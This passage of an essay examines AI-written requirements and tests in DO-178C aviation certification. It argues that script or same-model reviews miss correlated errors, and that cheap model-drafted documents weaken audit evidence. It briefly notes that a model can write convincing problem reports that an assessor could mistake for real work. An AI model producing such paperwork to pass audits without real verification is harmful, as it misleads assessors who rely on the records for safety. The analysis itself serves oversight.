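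The standard allows a project to use a tool in this role "to achieve equivalence to the human verification activity", as Appéré and Bello summarise it. Whether a tool is equivalent therefore depends on what the human would have done. If the job is to count the requirements that have a test with a matching number, a script does it as well as a person, and more reliably.

But matching identifiers with a script doesn't meet most of the objectives that require independence. At Level B, someone independent has to confirm that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, which means reading both and judging whether one satisfies the other. A script that finds "REQ-003" in one file and "ATP-003" in another does neither, and it would pass a smoke-sensor test that never supplies an invalid reading. The script is independent of the AI, but the AI wrote both the requirement and the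 test, and no one has independently compared them.

Other parts of the manual are more careful, stating that the scripts themselves may need qualification and that a Designated Engineering Representative will review Level A software. However, its summary of the standard is unreliable. For Level D, it lists three planning objectives and three configuration management objectives, whereas Holloway and Graydon found two planning objectives and six for configuration management.

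Replacing the script with a second language model would come closer to a real review, since a model can compare the two texts, but both models may make the same mistakes. If a model misreads 10% of requirements when it writes tests, and a reviewer with unrelated weaknesses catches 70% of the bad tests, 3% remain wrong. If the reviewer is the same model and repeats half of the original misreadings, it can catch only 70% of the other half, and 6.5% remain wrong. These rates are invented, but a team could estimate its own by planting errors and counting how many the reviewer finds.

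### What a cheap document tells an assessor

An assessor learns from a document's contents and from the fact that somebody took the trouble to produce it. Suppose that careful teams have a complete, coherent set of requirements and links ready for the audit 95% of the time, and careless teams 30% of the time. An assessor is then about three times as likely to find such a set if the team is careful. If a language model lets careless teams reach 95% too, the set is equally likely from either kind of team, and the assessor can't use its existence to tell them apart.

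The table assumes that half of all teams are careful. All the figures are illustrative.

| Share of teams with the documents | Chance that the team is careful if the documents exist | Chance that it is careful if they are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Careful 95%, careless 30% | 76% | 7% |
| Careful 95%, careless 95% | 50% | 50% |

The second row also shows that the assessor loses a useful warning sign. A missing document used to be strong evidence of carelessness, at 70 to 5, or 14 to 1. In certified aviation, every project must have the documents before approval, so assessors could probably never learn much from their existence alone. They could learn a lot from an incoherent or hurried set, but a model can tidy that up too.

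Something similar has happened in hiring. Galdin and Silbert (*Making Talk Cheap*, 2025) studied written applications on Freelancer.com, where a letter tailored to the job had been a sign of an able worker. When they simulated a market in which employers could learn nothing from these letters, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

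*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies what happened when an online labour platform gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. The letters became better tailored to the jobs, but the correlation between tailoring and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. Employers began to give more weight to applicants' work histories.

Unlike a cover letter, whose main purpose is to impress, an accurate requirement helps a tester or maintainer no matter who wrote it or how little effort it took. If a model drafts the six hours' worth of paperwork that stops an engineer from changing "five" to "three", fewer specifications could go stale. Making documents easier to write therefore weakens them as evidence of care, but may make them more useful to the people who work with them.

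Assessors could respond as the employers did and look for evidence that is still hard to produce. They could ask an engineer why the wait is five seconds, change the code to see whether a test fails, or trace a problem report to the resulting repair. A model can write a convincing problem report too, so the assessor would have to find the repair in the version history. These checks take more time per project than reading a matrix, and both the FAA and EASA are now reviewing many projects less closely.

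### Traceability for instructions to AI systems

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) applies aviation's rules to the governance of AI by matching DO-178C's criteria for requirements, such as being unambiguous, consistent and verifiable, to the principles of its own scheme, PromptQ. It argues that tracing between requirements and code in both directions depends on formal syntax and predictable compilation, which give the two "a common formal substrate". By that reasoning, the link between a written instruction and a language model's behaviour would be much weaker.

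Aviation is less formal than this suggests, because most of its requirements are in ordinary language and people have to check them by reading. It still differs from AI, because a reviewer of flight software can point to the lines of code that implement a requirement, while a developer who instructs a language model to refuse dangerous requests has no such lines to show. The developer can still link the instruction to tests of the model's behaviour. A regulator that copied DO-178C's documentation duties could therefore ask for the links from requirements to tests, but would need something other than code review to find behaviour that nobody asked for.
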